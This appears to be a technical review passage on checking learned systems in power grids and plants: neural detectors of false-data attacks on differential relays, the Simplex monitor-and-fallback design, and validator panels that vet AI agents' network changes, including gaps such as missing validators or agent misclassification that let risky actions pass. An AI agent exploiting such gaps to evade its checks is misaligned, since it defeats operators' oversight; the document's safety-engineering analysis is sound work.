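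A hidden fault requires a different detector. *Unmasking Covert Intrusions* (2024) proposes one that compares the readings at the two ends of the line with a physical model of the line. If the readings don't match the model and the relay has not picked up, the detector declares an attack only after a neural network confirms a fault on the protected line. To clear the fault, such a detector would need the authority to trip the breaker.

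### From pickup to a decision

When the relay picks up, the check collects a window of current samples centred on that moment. The window is 10 ms long for an AC relay and 4 ms for a DC relay, because DC faults develop faster. The AC check therefore needs 5 ms of data from after pickup, although Saber and colleagues measured a decision about 1.2 ms after pickup.

The AC window has six channels, one for each of the three phases at each end of the line. The DC window has four, one for each of the two poles at each end. At 1,000 samples a second, the rate used in the study's hardware test, a window holds about 60 numbers for AC and 16 for DC.

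Several earlier checks relied on how much the current grew after pickup, which is unreliable when inverters limit the current. Saber and colleagues use raw samples instead, so the network can learn how the phases and the two ends change together.

A recurrent network reads the samples in order and updates a running summary, called the hidden state, at each step:

h(t) = tanh(W₁h(t − 1) + W₂x(t))

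Here x(t) is the set of currents at step t, h(t − 1) is the summary from the step before, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights set by training. The function tanh keeps each result between −1 and 1. Suppose the summary is a single number, starting at 0, with W₁ = 0.5 and W₂ = 1. The summary ends at 0.36 after the inputs 0, 1, 0 and at 0.76 after the inputs 0, 0, 1. The result depends on the order of the samples as well as their values, which helps the network identify how a disturbance developed.

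The network has three recurrent layers, followed by two ordinary layers and an output layer, and its 14,817 parameters take up about 58 kilobytes. The output layer gives one score to "fault" (F) and one to "attack" (A), and turns them into a probability:

p(attack) = eᴬ / (eᶠ + eᴬ), where the exponents are the two scores

The probability of a fault is whatever remains. The relay trips only if the network classifies the event as a fault.

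During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty for wrong answers. The penalty is −ln(1 − p) for a real fault and −ln p for an attack, where p is the network's estimate of the probability of an attack. If the network gives a real fault a 10 per cent chance of being an attack, the penalty is 0.11; if it gives a 90 per cent chance, the penalty is 2.30. An equally confident mistake about an attack gets the same penalty, even though blocking the relay during a real fault is usually more dangerous than failing to block an attack. The automatic search that chose the number of layers maximised overall accuracy, which also counts both mistakes equally. A designer could penalise blocked faults more heavily and accept that more attacks would get through.

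### The simulated faults and attacks

The training data came from a simulated microgrid disconnected from the main grid. Its AC side is based on a standard 33-bus test network, and a converter links it to a six-bus DC side. Every power source connects through a current-limiting inverter or converter.

Saber and colleagues simulated 1,000 faults on one AC line. The faults involved eleven combinations of phases and ground, nine positions along the line, different starting points in the current's cycle and impedances from 0 to 200 ohms. They also simulated 600 faults of three types on one DC line. They then created as many attacks as faults for each relay by altering the size or timing of the remote current until the relay's trip condition was met. Some attacks coincided with the switching of a generator or a load. They trained the network on a random 80 per cent of the cases and tested it on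 the rest.

The highest fault impedances may have added little to the test. If the microgrid keeps the 33-bus network's usual voltage of 12.66 kV, a 200-ohm fault from one phase to ground draws about 37 amperes. The relay's limit is never below 50 amperes, so the relay would not pick up and the check would have nothing to review.

### How well the network performed

| Test | AC | DC |
|---|---|---|
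| One line: faults confirmed | 99.5% | 100% |
| One line: attacks blocked | 98.3% | 99.17% |
| One line: overall accuracy | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| All lines, shared network: lowest accuracy on any line | 99.67% | above 99% |
| The same with measurement noise | 97.13% | 98.26% |

The published results for the DC line contain an error. They list the share of attacks misclassified as faults as 0.07 per cent, but if the network blocked 99.17 per cent, the remainder is 0.83 per cent. One missed attack in a test set of 120 would also give 0.83 per cent.

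The AC network wrongly blocked 0.5 per cent of faults, which should be one case out of 200. In the invented example earlier, the same rate made missed trips six times as common.

Training a separate network for every relay would take a lot of work, so Saber and colleagues also trained one network for all 32 AC relays and another for the six DC relays. They simulated 25,344 faults and 25,600 attacks on the AC side, and 3,456 faults and 3,600 attacks on the DC side. Even on its worst line, the shared AC network did better than the earlier single-line network, perhaps because it trained on about 20,000 faults instead of 800. But the training set included examples from every line, so the result is only weak evidence of how the network would perform on a new line or in another microgrid.

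The networks were less accurate when Saber and colleagues added random noise of about 1 per cent of the signal to all the currents without retraining them. On the AC side, the error rate on the worst line rose from 0.33 to 2.87 per cent, though they describe the loss of accuracy as marginal. They also describe this much noise as typical of practical systems, so the noisy results are probably the better guide to performance in a substation. An obvious next step would be to add noise to the training data.

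The design is older than the 2026 paper. Abdelsamie's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Developing Cyber-Immune Line Current Differential Relays*, describes a recurrent network for the same kind of microgrid. The lowest accuracy in the thesis is also 97.13 per cent, so the two works probably report the same experiment and do not independently confirm each other.

### Why weak faults and mild attacks look alike

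Most of the faults the AC network blocked were high-impedance faults close to the relay, and most of the attacks it let through changed the remote current only slightly.

The relay's equations help explain the confusion. Suppose the line carries 0.20 kA and an attacker shrinks the remote reading to −0.09 kA. D is then 0.11 kA, which exceeds L at 0.108 kA, so the relay picks up. Now suppose there is no attacker, but a branch touches the line and diverts 0.11 kA into the ground. If the inverters feeding the line do not raise their output, the local reading stays at +0.20 kA and the remote one shrinks to −0.09 kA, the same two values the relay received during the attack.

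A real fault can be distinguished from the attack in the few milliseconds when the change happens, because the fault disturbs the waveform at both ends of the line while the attack leaves the local one unchanged. A weaker fault causes a smaller local disturbance, and that of a very weak fault is lost in the noise. If several lines share one learned check, there is also the problem that the same difference in current can mean a fault on a heavily loaded line and a mild attack on a lightly loaded one.

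More training examples would help the network find the best dividing line between the two classes, but they cannot separate cases that overlap. Separating those cases would take different information, such as voltages.

### Features chosen by engineers

An earlier design calculates a few quantities from the currents and gives only those to a small network. In *A Learning-Based Framework for Detecting Cyber-Attacks Against Line Current Differential Relays*, Ayad, Salama and colleagues (2021) started with many candidate quantities and repeatedly discarded the least useful. They kept differential quantities and "superimposed" ones, which isolate the change since the disturbance began. When the relay picks up, it calculates these quantities and trips only if the network confirms a fault. In tests on a simulated 39-bus transmission grid, the check worked across operating conditions and tolerated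 sensor errors.

Saber and colleagues tried this type of network on their microgrid, using features based on current magnitudes and phase angles. It was 92.79 per cent accurate on the AC line and 96.4 per cent accurate on the DC line, about 6 and 3 percentage points below the recurrent network. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older design because researchers developed it for transmission lines with much larger fault currents. Still, the results suggest that a utility cannot move a detector from a transmission line to a microgrid without redesigning it.

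### Checks that trust only the local current

A check can ignore the remote current and use only the local one, which the assumed attacker cannot alter. *Anomaly-Based Detection of Cyberattacks on Line Current Differential Relays* (2022) does this with an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds unusual examples by splitting the data at random. Suppose the local current rises to between four and six times its normal value in the training faults. One or two random splits can separate a new event with no rise from these faults, while a typical fault takes many splits to separate. The relay trips only if the event resembles a real fault.

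The researchers tested the forest on a simulated nine-bus transmission grid and reported that it accurately detected several kinds of attack. The forest never uses the remote reading, so it does not matter how the attacker falsified it. But in the microgrid comparison, the forest's accuracy was only 89.47 per cent on the AC line and 91.64 per cent on the DC line, the lowest of the three designs. It relied on the size of the local current, which inverters limit.

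Alizadeh, Jaseemuddin and colleagues, in *Integrated IDS and OT-SDN for Strengthening Cybersecurity Posture of Differential Protection*, also use only the local current, but without machine learning. Their transient monitor fits a sine wave to the most recent samples and subtracts it from the measured current. Under steady load, the remainder is almost zero. If a fault raises the current from 0.20 to 0.30 kA halfway through a one-cycle window, the best-fitting wave has a peak of 0.25 kA and misses the real peaks by 0.05 kA. If the relay picks up and the remainder is below a set limit, the monitor blocks the trip and signals the network controller to move the relay's data to another communication channel.

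This is much easier to inspect than a neural network and needs no training data. Its limit is still hard to choose, because a weak fault that raises the current by only 0.01 kA leaves a remainder of 0.005 kA. Alizadeh and colleagues demonstrated the monitor in two simulated cases, one false trip and one hidden fault, and reported no error rates or response time. Their rule for hidden faults also looks too simple. It signals an attack whenever the monitor detects a disturbance and the relay does not trip, but this also happens when the fault is on a neighbouring line and the relay is right not to trip.

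Neighbouring faults can mislead any check that uses only the local current. They disturb that current, so an attacker who falsifies the remote reading at the same moment can make a healthy line trip. Abdelsamie calls this a sympathetic-tripping attack and proposes a larger network that uses voltages as well as currents.

The local sensors may not be safe either. In many modern substations, a merging unit digitises the readings and sends them to the relay over a local network, which an attacker might reach. *A Hidden Surveillant Transmission Line Protection Layer for Cyber-Attack Resilience* proposes giving the check a second, isolated set of measuring devices, which send their readings to a recurrent network. The relay and the check then no longer share these inputs, but the utility has to pay for the extra equipment.

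### Learning from faults alone

Saber and colleagues had to invent the attacks in their training data because there are hardly any recordings of attacks on relays. Real attacks may differ from the invented ones. Khaw, Jahromi and colleagues therefore argue in *A Deep Learning-Based Cyberattack Detection System for Transmission Protective Relays* (2020) for training on faults alone and treating everything unfamiliar as an attack.

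The check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. After training on faults, the network rebuilds similar faults well and other waveforms badly. The check raises an alarm, or blocks the trip, when the rebuilding error exceeds 1.5 times the largest error on the training data.

Jahromi, Jahromi and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity Enhancement of Transformer Differential Protection Using Machine Learning*, tested a simple version, an autoencoder, on a relay that protects a transformer by comparing the currents on its two sides. They simulated 10,000 faults, and the autoencoder compressed each 10 ms window from 288 samples to 16 numbers. The attacks multiplied the currents on one side by 1.1 to 5 or replaced them with false data. The autoencoder caught every attack and never stopped the relay from responding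 to a real fault. All the faults involved all three phases, so the test did not cover faults on one or two phases.

Khaw and colleagues did a broader study, which covered distance, overcurrent and differential relays on a transmission line and used 50,820 simulations for each type of fault. Their autoencoder detected every attack that used random false data or altered sensor settings. When the attacker replayed a recording of a real fault, it detected between 82 and 96 per cent of attacks, depending on the relay and the fault. It missed the attack when the recording was perfectly synchronised, because the readings were essentially those of a real fault.

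This autoencoder is also slow. It works on a 50 ms window and needed about 25 ms of falsified data, plus nearly 4 ms of computing, to recognise an attack. The total of 29 ms is almost two cycles, and Khaw and colleagues warn that a commercial relay may trip sooner.

Blocking everything unfamiliar helps against new attacks but is dangerous when a real fault is unusual. The faults in Khaw and colleagues' training data all had zero impedance, so the autoencoder might mistake a fault through a tree branch for an attack and block a needed trip. They list fault impedance among the conditions that still need study. A utility that chooses this design should probably put more effort into collecting a wide range of faults than into imagining attacks.

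### Language models reading currents as text

Saber, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays*, tested whether a language model could check a transformer relay. They wrote out a 20 ms window of six currents, 192 numbers in all, as text with a short label for each phase and side. They trained small existing models on about 50,000 simulated faults and attacks. The best, DistilBERT, blocked 97.62 per cent of attacks and no faults. It took 5.39 ms per decision on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

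The text format seems to add little. A recurrent network that read the numbers directly blocked 96.98 per cent of the attacks, also without blocking a fault. With strong noise, at about 3 per cent of the signal, DistilBERT's overall accuracy fell to 89.61 per cent, while the recurrent network's stayed at 99.77 per cent. Changing the order in which the text listed the currents lowered DistilBERT's detection rate to 94.56 per cent.

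Saber, Jafari and colleagues prefer the language model because engineers can see which parts of the input received most weight. In one example, these parts coincided with the start of the attack. Seeing the weights may help an engineer investigate an event, but it does not explain why the model classified those parts of the waveform as an attack. The smaller network looks like the better choice for making the decision.

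The study also shows that overall accuracy can be misleading. Its results imply that only about 7 per cent of the test cases were attacks. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, missed nearly a third of them and still had an accuracy of 97.64 per cent. Separate rates for faults and attacks are more informative.

### Checking the settings instead of the currents

These detectors all look for false measurements, but wrong settings cause far more of the recorded false trips. *Enhanced Adaptive Overcurrent Protection Scheme for AC Microgrid* (Jagan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem with written rules. The microgrid has up to 14 active relays and four operating modes, each with its own group of relay settings. The mode depends on whether the microgrid is connected to the main grid and how its lines are joined. An automation controller continuously checks for relays with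 the wrong settings, whether the cause is a mistake or an intruder.

They tested the scheme with commercial relays connected to a real-time simulation. The scheme needs no examples of attacks, and an engineer can read its rules. It cannot recognise a false measurement, so it would complement a check on the currents.

### Events that are neither faults nor attacks

Saber and colleagues' network classifies each event as either a fault on the protected line or an attack, and it was trained only on those two kinds of event. Field records contain many false trips caused by neither. The relay filters out most harmless events before they reach the check, but an independent check would be most useful for the ones that do cause pickup.

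One example is energising a transformer. When an operator connects it, its iron core can briefly draw a large, distorted current on one side with no matching current on the other. A relay that compares the two sides may treat this as a fault, so many transformer relays check for the typical distortion and block the trip when they detect it. A line relay can have the same problem if a transformer is connected partway along its line.

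An excessive current can also saturate a current transformer's magnetic core and distort its output. Suppose a fault on another line draws 0.60 kA through a healthy line, and the remote current transformer saturates and reports only half of it. The readings are +0.60 and −0.30 kA, so D is 0.30 kA, which exceeds L (0.293 kA), and the relay picks up. The remote reading is wrong even though no attacker has changed anything.

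A two-class network must still output one of its two answers. If it outputs "fault", the healthy line trips, as it would have without the check. If it outputs "attack", the line correctly stays connected, but the utility may investigate an attack that never happened. The worst case is a sensor that saturates during a real fault on the line, because the answer "attack" then blocks a needed trip.

The table gives each design's expected behaviour, based on how the design works, because the studies did not test these events separately.

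| Event that causes pickup | Two-class network | Autoencoder trained on faults | Local transient monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer energisation | Unpredictable | Probably blocks the trip | Allows the trip |
| Sensor saturates during a fault elsewhere | Unpredictable | Probably blocks the trip | Allows the trip |
| Sensor saturates during a fault on the line | Unpredictable | May block a needed trip | Allows the trip |
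| Corrupted data packet under steady load | Probably blocks the trip | Probably blocks the trip | Blocks the trip |

A corrupted packet is the easiest of these events for the check to handle because, like an attack, it changes the remote reading but not the local one. The check would probably respond correctly, but only because it misclassified the corruption as an attack.

### Letting the check abstain

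The network can assign a high probability to one class even when an event resembles neither. Its two probabilities always add up to one, and they depend only on the difference between the scores. If an unfamiliar waveform scores 8 for "attack" and 2 for "fault", the network outputs a 99.8 per cent probability of an attack. Ignoring answers below, say, 95 per cent would help with weak faults that fall between the two classes, but it would not reliably catch events that belong to neither.

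More classes would help with events that the designer can foresee. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) uses 18 classes, one for normal operation and 17 for faults and attacks, in a simulated grid with both rotating generators and inverters. A relay check could have classes for energisation and saturation, which would also let it block some of the false trips that occur without an attacker. It would need enough examples of each class. The training data in that study lasted 22 seconds in total, little more than a second per class on average. The relay check would still assign any unforeseen event to one of its classes.

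An autoencoder measures how unfamiliar an event is. Khaw and colleagues label unfamiliar events as attacks, but a designer could have the check abstain on them instead. The autoencoder would be trained on data that includes attacks, and would first test whether an event resembles that data. Only events that do would go on to a two-class network, which would classify them as faults or attacks. None of the relay checks described above works this way. The transient monitor comes closest, because it blocks a trip only when the local current is undisturbed and otherwise leaves the decision to the relay.

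A breaker must either open or stay closed, so the designer has to choose a default for when the check abstains, as for when it fails. Delaying the trip by two cycles would filter out a corrupted packet and perhaps a brief saturation, but energisation currents often last longer. If the default is to block the trip, the relay could fail to trip on any unfamiliar fault, which is hard to justify unless fast backup protection covers the same line.

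## Checking a learned controller and falling back to a simple one

Checking a controller that runs a pump, a valve or an inverter continuously differs from checking a relay, because a simpler controller can take over. The check only has to establish that the simple controller could still keep the plant safe after the learned controller's command, not that the command is a good one.

### The Simplex architecture

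The standard design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which grew out of work by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses how engineers could keep changing industrial software without making it less dependable. Simplex was first used to try out new controllers on running plants.

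*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of Simplex. A high-performance controller normally runs the plant, and nobody has to prove it safe. A fallback controller performs less well but is simple enough to analyse. A monitor decides which of the two drives the valves and motors. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

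A sorting program is a simple example. A fast, complicated routine sorts a list, and a short test checks that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the test fails, a slow but proven routine sorts the original list instead, so the final list is correct even if the fast routine is wrong. In a physical plant, nobody can restore the original state after a bad command, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback while it can still help.

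The design predates modern neural networks but suits them well because it doesn't depend on how the first controller works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the runtime safety layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models.

### The states from which the fallback can recover

The state of a plant is the set of quantities that determine what it can do next, such as a tank's level and inflow. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller could take over from it and keep the plant safe from then on. Some safe states are not recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but its brakes can no longer stop it in time.

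The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback before the plant leaves the recoverable states, which means before it reaches the safety limit. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for when to switch. Before each control period, the monitor checks the learned controller's proposed command. It switches to the fallback if the command could make the plant unsafe at any moment during the period, or leave it in an unrecoverable state at the end. If the plant starts in a recoverable state, it then stays safe indefinitely, because every period ends in a state from which the fallback can take over.

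Consider a tank whose level must stay below 10 m. At full inflow the level rises by 0.02 m/s. The monitor takes 1 s to respond, and the fallback controller closes an inlet valve, which takes 30 s. If water keeps entering at the full rate until the valve has shut, the level rises by

(1 + 30) × 0.02 = 0.62 m

so control must pass to the fallback by 9.38 m. At 9.5 m the tank is still half a metre below its limit, but it is already too late, since the level could reach 10.12 m.

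If the gauge may read 5 cm too low, the monitor must switch at a reading of 9.33 m, because the true level could already be 9.38 m. The plant's existing high-level trip at 10 m stays unchanged and still operates if the monitor or the valve fails. An engineer would probably have the monitor switch slightly earlier, because in the worst case the level would otherwise just reach 10 m and set off the trip.

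The table shows how slower or less accurate equipment reduces the room left for the learned controller.

| Valve closing time | Possible gauge error | Reading at which control must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | none | 9.38 m |
| 30 s | 5 cm | 9.33 m |
| 30 s | 20 cm | 9.18 m |
| 60 s | 5 cm | 8.73 m |
| 60 s | 20 cm | 8.58 m |

Suppose the learned controller saves money by filling the tank when electricity is cheap, and may use any level from 8 m upwards. With the 30-second valve and the better gauge, it can use a range of 1.33 m. The 60-second valve reduces that range to 0.73 m, a little over half as much.

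Knowing more about the equipment can allow a later handover. The calculation above is pessimistic because a half-closed valve lets in less water. If the inflow falls steadily to zero over the 30 seconds, the level rises by only 0.32 m, and the handover could wait until 9.68 m with a perfect gauge. But the monitor would then depend on the valve closing steadily, which it would not do if it stuck halfway.

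### A switching rule for a microgrid

A tank has one limit and a simple motion. For a microgrid with several interacting power sources, nobody can find the recoverable states with a line of arithmetic. Damare and colleagues instead use a barrier certificate, a function h of the plant's state that is negative in every unsafe state. Under the fallback controller it also satisfies

dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

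where σ is a function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. As h approaches zero, the condition allows it to fall only more and more slowly, and at zero it cannot fall at all. A plant that starts with a positive h therefore stays safe under the fallback.

The monitor predicts h one control period ahead, using its current value and its rates of change under the proposed command:

predicted h = h + ηh′ + η²h″/2 + …

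Here η is the length of the period, and h′ and h″ are the first and second derivatives. The sum leaves out the higher terms, so Damare and colleagues calculate λ, the largest error this can cause. The monitor switches if the predicted h minus λ is zero or less, or if the plant could leave the range of states for which λ holds.

Suppose h is 0.05 and falling at 10 per second, and the period is 3.2 ms. The predicted h is 0.05 − 0.032 = 0.018. The learned controller keeps running if λ = 0.005, but the fallback takes over if λ = 0.02. As with the tank's gauge, uncertainty reduces the operating range.

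The rule was tested on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network with four hidden layers controlled the solar inverter's voltage, which had to stay within 3 per cent of 0.48 kV. The fallback was a droop controller, a standard design that adjusts voltage in proportion to the power the inverter delivers.

To test whether the monitor switched too early, the researchers replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Across 100 runs, the monitor switched at 0.4921 kV on average, 0.46 per cent below the limit of 0.4944 kV. This was about three control periods, or 9 ms, before the voltage would have crossed the limit.

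They also searched 100,000 starting states for small disturbances that would make the neural controller act unsafely. They found eight, six and five such disturbances in three versions of the microgrid. All of them led to a voltage violation when the neural controller ran alone, and none did with the monitor in place.

The proof behind the rule applies to a mathematical model of the microgrid. The model's voltage differed from that in the more detailed real-time simulation by up to 0.21 per cent, nearly half the average margin at which the monitor switched. The method does not yet handle noisy dynamics or a battery that changes between charging and discharging. The margin would probably have to be larger on a real microgrid.

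### Looking further ahead when the model is wrong

Tests on a real robot show that such a margin can become much larger. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The team calculated the recoverable states in advance, which took over an hour and a half per fallback controller on a laptop. While the robot drives, the monitor only has to predict the state that the next command will lead to and look up whether it is recoverable.

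The system was tested with the main controller's steering reversed. In 4,000 simulated runs, predicting one 50-millisecond period ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The simulations used the same simplified equations used to calculate the recoverable states.

On the real robot, the same one-step prediction failed in every configuration, and the largest deviation was 11.44 m. The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Predicting ten periods ahead prevented most violations, and predicting fifteen periods (0.75 s) ahead kept the robot within 0.69 m in every test.

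Jäger and colleagues found the fifteen periods by trial, so their proof no longer covers the system that worked. The monitor was fast enough, taking 0.028 ms on average and at most 4.13 ms over about 82,000 decisions.

A designer can also compensate for a rough model by underestimating the set of recoverable states. Nesti and colleagues did this for an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright. Their monitor switches to the simple controller as soon as the current state leaves an ellipsoid of states known to be recoverable, without making any predictions. They acknowledge that one bad command could take the pendulum from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state. This never happened in their experiments, because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true set of recoverable states.

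### Handing control back

The fallback controller soon brings the plant away from the limit, and the monitor then needs a rule for when the learned controller may resume. If the learned controller resumes at about the level where the fallback took over, the two may alternate rapidly. In the tank, if the learned controller resumed at 9.32 m and restored full inflow, the water would reach the 9.33 m limit half a second later. Resuming at 9.00 m allows at least 16.5 s before the water reaches the limit and reduces wear on the valve.

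Damare and colleagues let the neural controller resume when h is at least as large as the amount it would change over m control periods at its current rate, and the state is far enough inside the permitted range. The fallback kept control for an average of seven or eight periods with m = 2, and 16 to 19 periods with m = 4. Returning control early does not endanger the plant, because the monitor can switch back to the fallback, but it causes more switching.

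The system also retrains the neural network while the fallback is in control. After retraining with m = 3 or 4, the network handled all the dangerous starting states found earlier, but with m = 2 it still failed on some. A network that changes during operation would normally be hard to approve, but here the safety argument depends on the monitor and the fallback, so retraining does not affect it.

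The pendulum monitor uses one number, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. It switches to the fallback when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the learned controller only when the number falls below 0.1. If the cause of a switch may still be present, the return should wait for a person. Nesti and colleagues also built a small rover whose safety stop lasts until an operator acknowledges it.

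### Several fallback controllers

A fallback that can recover from a wide range of states may be slower than one that can recover from fewer. Jäger and colleagues gave their robot two versions of the same path-following controller, which ran at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s. The monitor accepts a command if either version could recover from the predicted state, and it records which one. If neither could recover after the next command, the recorded version takes over, because the monitor has already checked that it can recover from the present state. Control may later pass to the faster version.

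In the idealised simulation, adding a faster fallback controller to the slower one brought modest gains. The robot could drift 0.44 m on average before the monitor intervened, up from 0.41 m with the slower controller alone, and recovery took 2.5 s, down from 2.8 s. On the real robot with a ten-period prediction, the only three violations occurred with both controllers installed, and Jäger and colleagues traced them to direct switches to the faster one. Each extra fallback adds transitions to test, so a plant should probably start with only one.

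### Correcting the command instead of switching

A monitor can also change an unsafe command just enough to make it acceptable. Suppose the tank is at 9.60 m and the learned controller asks for an inflow that would raise the level by 0.02 m/s. After 31 seconds the level would be 10.22 m, so a Simplex monitor would close the valve. A correcting filter calculates the largest rate r that still leaves the fallback enough time:

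9.60 + 31r ≤ 10, so r ≤ 0.0129 m/s

The filter reduces the command to 0.0129 m/s, about two-thirds of the requested rate. At 9.90 m it would allow 0.0032 m/s, so the level rises more slowly as it approaches 10 m. The learned controller keeps running, and the valve never has to close abruptly.

With a single valve, this takes one division. In a plant with many interacting valves and pumps, the filter has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period to find the smallest change that satisfies all the limits. Jäger and colleagues point out that the solver may not finish in time, or that there may be no command that satisfies every limit. A filter can also turn on and off rapidly near a limit and wear out the equipment. A plant that uses one still needs a fallback for when the filter fails to produce a valid command.

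Another variant blends the two controllers' commands:

command = (1 − w) × learned command + w × fallback command

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the plant approaches its limit, so control passes smoothly. However, the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average command leads straight into it. Blending is less risky for the tank because both controllers only open or close the same valve.

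The rover uses a simple form of correction. Its laser scanner defines three zones around it. The outer two have speed limits of 1.5 and 1 m/s, and the innermost triggers a stop. When Nesti and colleagues doubled the neural network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the monitor capped them and the rover finished its course without a safety stop.

### What the two controllers may share

The pendulum and rover experiments ran both controllers on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into virtual machines. The monitor and the fallback had their own processor cores and memory and sole control of the motors. The neural network ran on an ordinary Linux system, and if its command arrived late, the pendulum's monitor treated that as a failure. This could have happened, since the slowest of 10,000 exchanges took 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available.

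This arrangement protects the fallback from a crash or an intrusion on the Linux side and costs less than adding a second computer. The two controllers still share a power supply, a chip and the hypervisor, so a defect in any of these could disable both.

In Bansal and colleagues' design for self-driving cars, when the learned driving system proposes an unsafe action, the monitor sends back the limit that the action would break, and the system plans again. The car brakes only if the second plan also fails the check. In simulations with an undetected obstacle ahead, the car completed 29 of 39 routes this way. A water works could similarly send its learned controller the largest permitted inflow and have it plan again.

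In the other direction, the monitor takes lane positions from the learned system so that it can tell whether an obstacle is actually in the way. This adds a risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let a be the probability that wrong lane data alone cause an accident, b the probability that a missed obstacle does, and c the probability that wrong lane data also mislead the monitor. If both detectors have failed, the probability of an accident is

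- a + b − ab without a monitor
- a with a monitor that ignores the lane data
- a + bc − abc with a monitor that uses them

With invented values of a = 0.2, b = 0.9 and c = 0.5, these come to 0.92, 0.20 and 0.56. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal. That may be fair if the two detectors rarely fail together, but when they do, sharing can remove much of the monitor's protection.

### Learned controllers already in service

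Google has used a learned controller to cool data centres since 2018. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud receive readings from thousands of sensors and choose the settings that should use the least energy. Google said at the time that the system discards actions in which it has low confidence and tests the rest against limits set by the data-centre operators. The local control system checks the command against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can switch back to the ordinary rule-based controls at any time. This design is close to Simplex, although Google described the fallback's limits in operational terms rather than as a calculated set of recoverable states.

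Energy savings grew from about 12 per cent to around 30 per cent within months. Google said it had kept the controller within a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability.

A learned controller from the automation company Yokogawa ran part of a distillation process at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022, moving valves that operators had previously adjusted by hand. Yokogawa had trained the controller on a simulator and reviewed its behaviour with plant staff before connecting it. The plant kept using it, and the companies later reported 40 per cent lower steam use than under manual control. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several such controllers were working together at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

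These deployments show that operators will accept learned control with limits around it. They are weaker evidence that the limits work, because energy or steam savings do not show whether the controller ever issued a dangerous command or how often a check stopped one.

### Vetting the decisions of AI agents

Telecom operators are starting to give AI agents control over network settings, and some of the agents' decisions have much larger consequences than others. *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026), a July proposal from the equipment maker Ericsson, describes a system that matches the amount of checking to the risk of each proposed action. The system scores the action on six features and adds the weighted scores, to a maximum of 21.

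| Score | Check before the action |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | None, but the system logs the action |
| 5–8 | Comparison with fixed limits |
| 9–12 | Approval by one independent validator |
| 13 or more | Approval by two of three validators, or by all three if emergency services are affected |

In Sharma's example, an energy-saving agent proposes to switch off a radio cell that has no traffic but is the only one in the area that carries emergency calls. The action scores 1 for affecting one cell, 3 for deactivation, 6 for emergency service, 2 for an autonomous agent and 1 for slow reversal. The sixth feature, which detects unusual patterns of repeated actions, scores 0. The total is 13, so all three validators must approve the action. One approves it because the cell is idle, but the other two reject it, so the cell stays on.

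The example also shows that the score is sensitive to how the operator classes the agent. If the operator had classed it as supervised, the total would have been 12 and a single validator would have decided. If that validator had been the one that checked only traffic, the area would have lost its emergency coverage.

Missing validators are another weakness. In one passage of the proposal, high-risk actions go to a human operator when no validator is available, while in another the check is reduced to a comparison with fixed limits. An action with no defined limits passes that comparison automatically. Sharma has not yet tested the design and recommends running it in logging-only mode first.

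*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tests a similar panel for cloud computing. Each change that an AI agent proposes goes to validators built on different language models, some of which can veto it. The test covered 500 scenarios, such as opening a firewall or deleting backups. Excluding ambiguous cases, a single validator approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe changes, and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, which is acceptable for a configuration change but far too slow for a relay.

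Neither design has a fallback controller, so a rejected action leaves the network as it was. This is safe only if the network does not need immediate action. When an agent is responding to a failure, blocking its action may be as harmful as wrongly blocking a relay.

### Whether a cautious monitor cancels the benefit

A common objection to Simplex is that a monitor strict enough to be safe will hand control to the fallback so often that the learned controller is not worth having. This can happen, as it did in one of Bansal and colleagues' tests, where the obstacle stood in a neighbouring lane and posed no danger. The learned system finished all ten routes on its own, but only one with the original monitor, which kept triggering emergency stops. When the monitor was given the lane positions, the system finished seven routes, still without a collision.

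The microgrid results are more encouraging. In 100 ordinary runs of each version of the microgrid, the monitor never took control from the neural network. The network brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 to 81.1 ms, depending on the version, while the droop controller took 102.3 to 115.7 ms. With a twelve-period prediction and a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, the robot needed about one intervention per run on a city route, and no intervention lasted much more than a second.

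How much caution a plant can afford depends on what the fallback costs. Suppose a learned controller uses 12 per cent less energy than the plant's present controls, and the fallback uses 5 per cent more. If the learned controller is in charge for a share p of the time, the saving is

12p − 5(1 − p) per cent

At p = 0.95 the saving is about 11 per cent. The monitor would have to reject the learned controller more than 70 per cent of the time (p below 0.29) to cancel the saving. That is a wide margin for an energy-saving controller, although the calculation leaves out the wear caused by switching.

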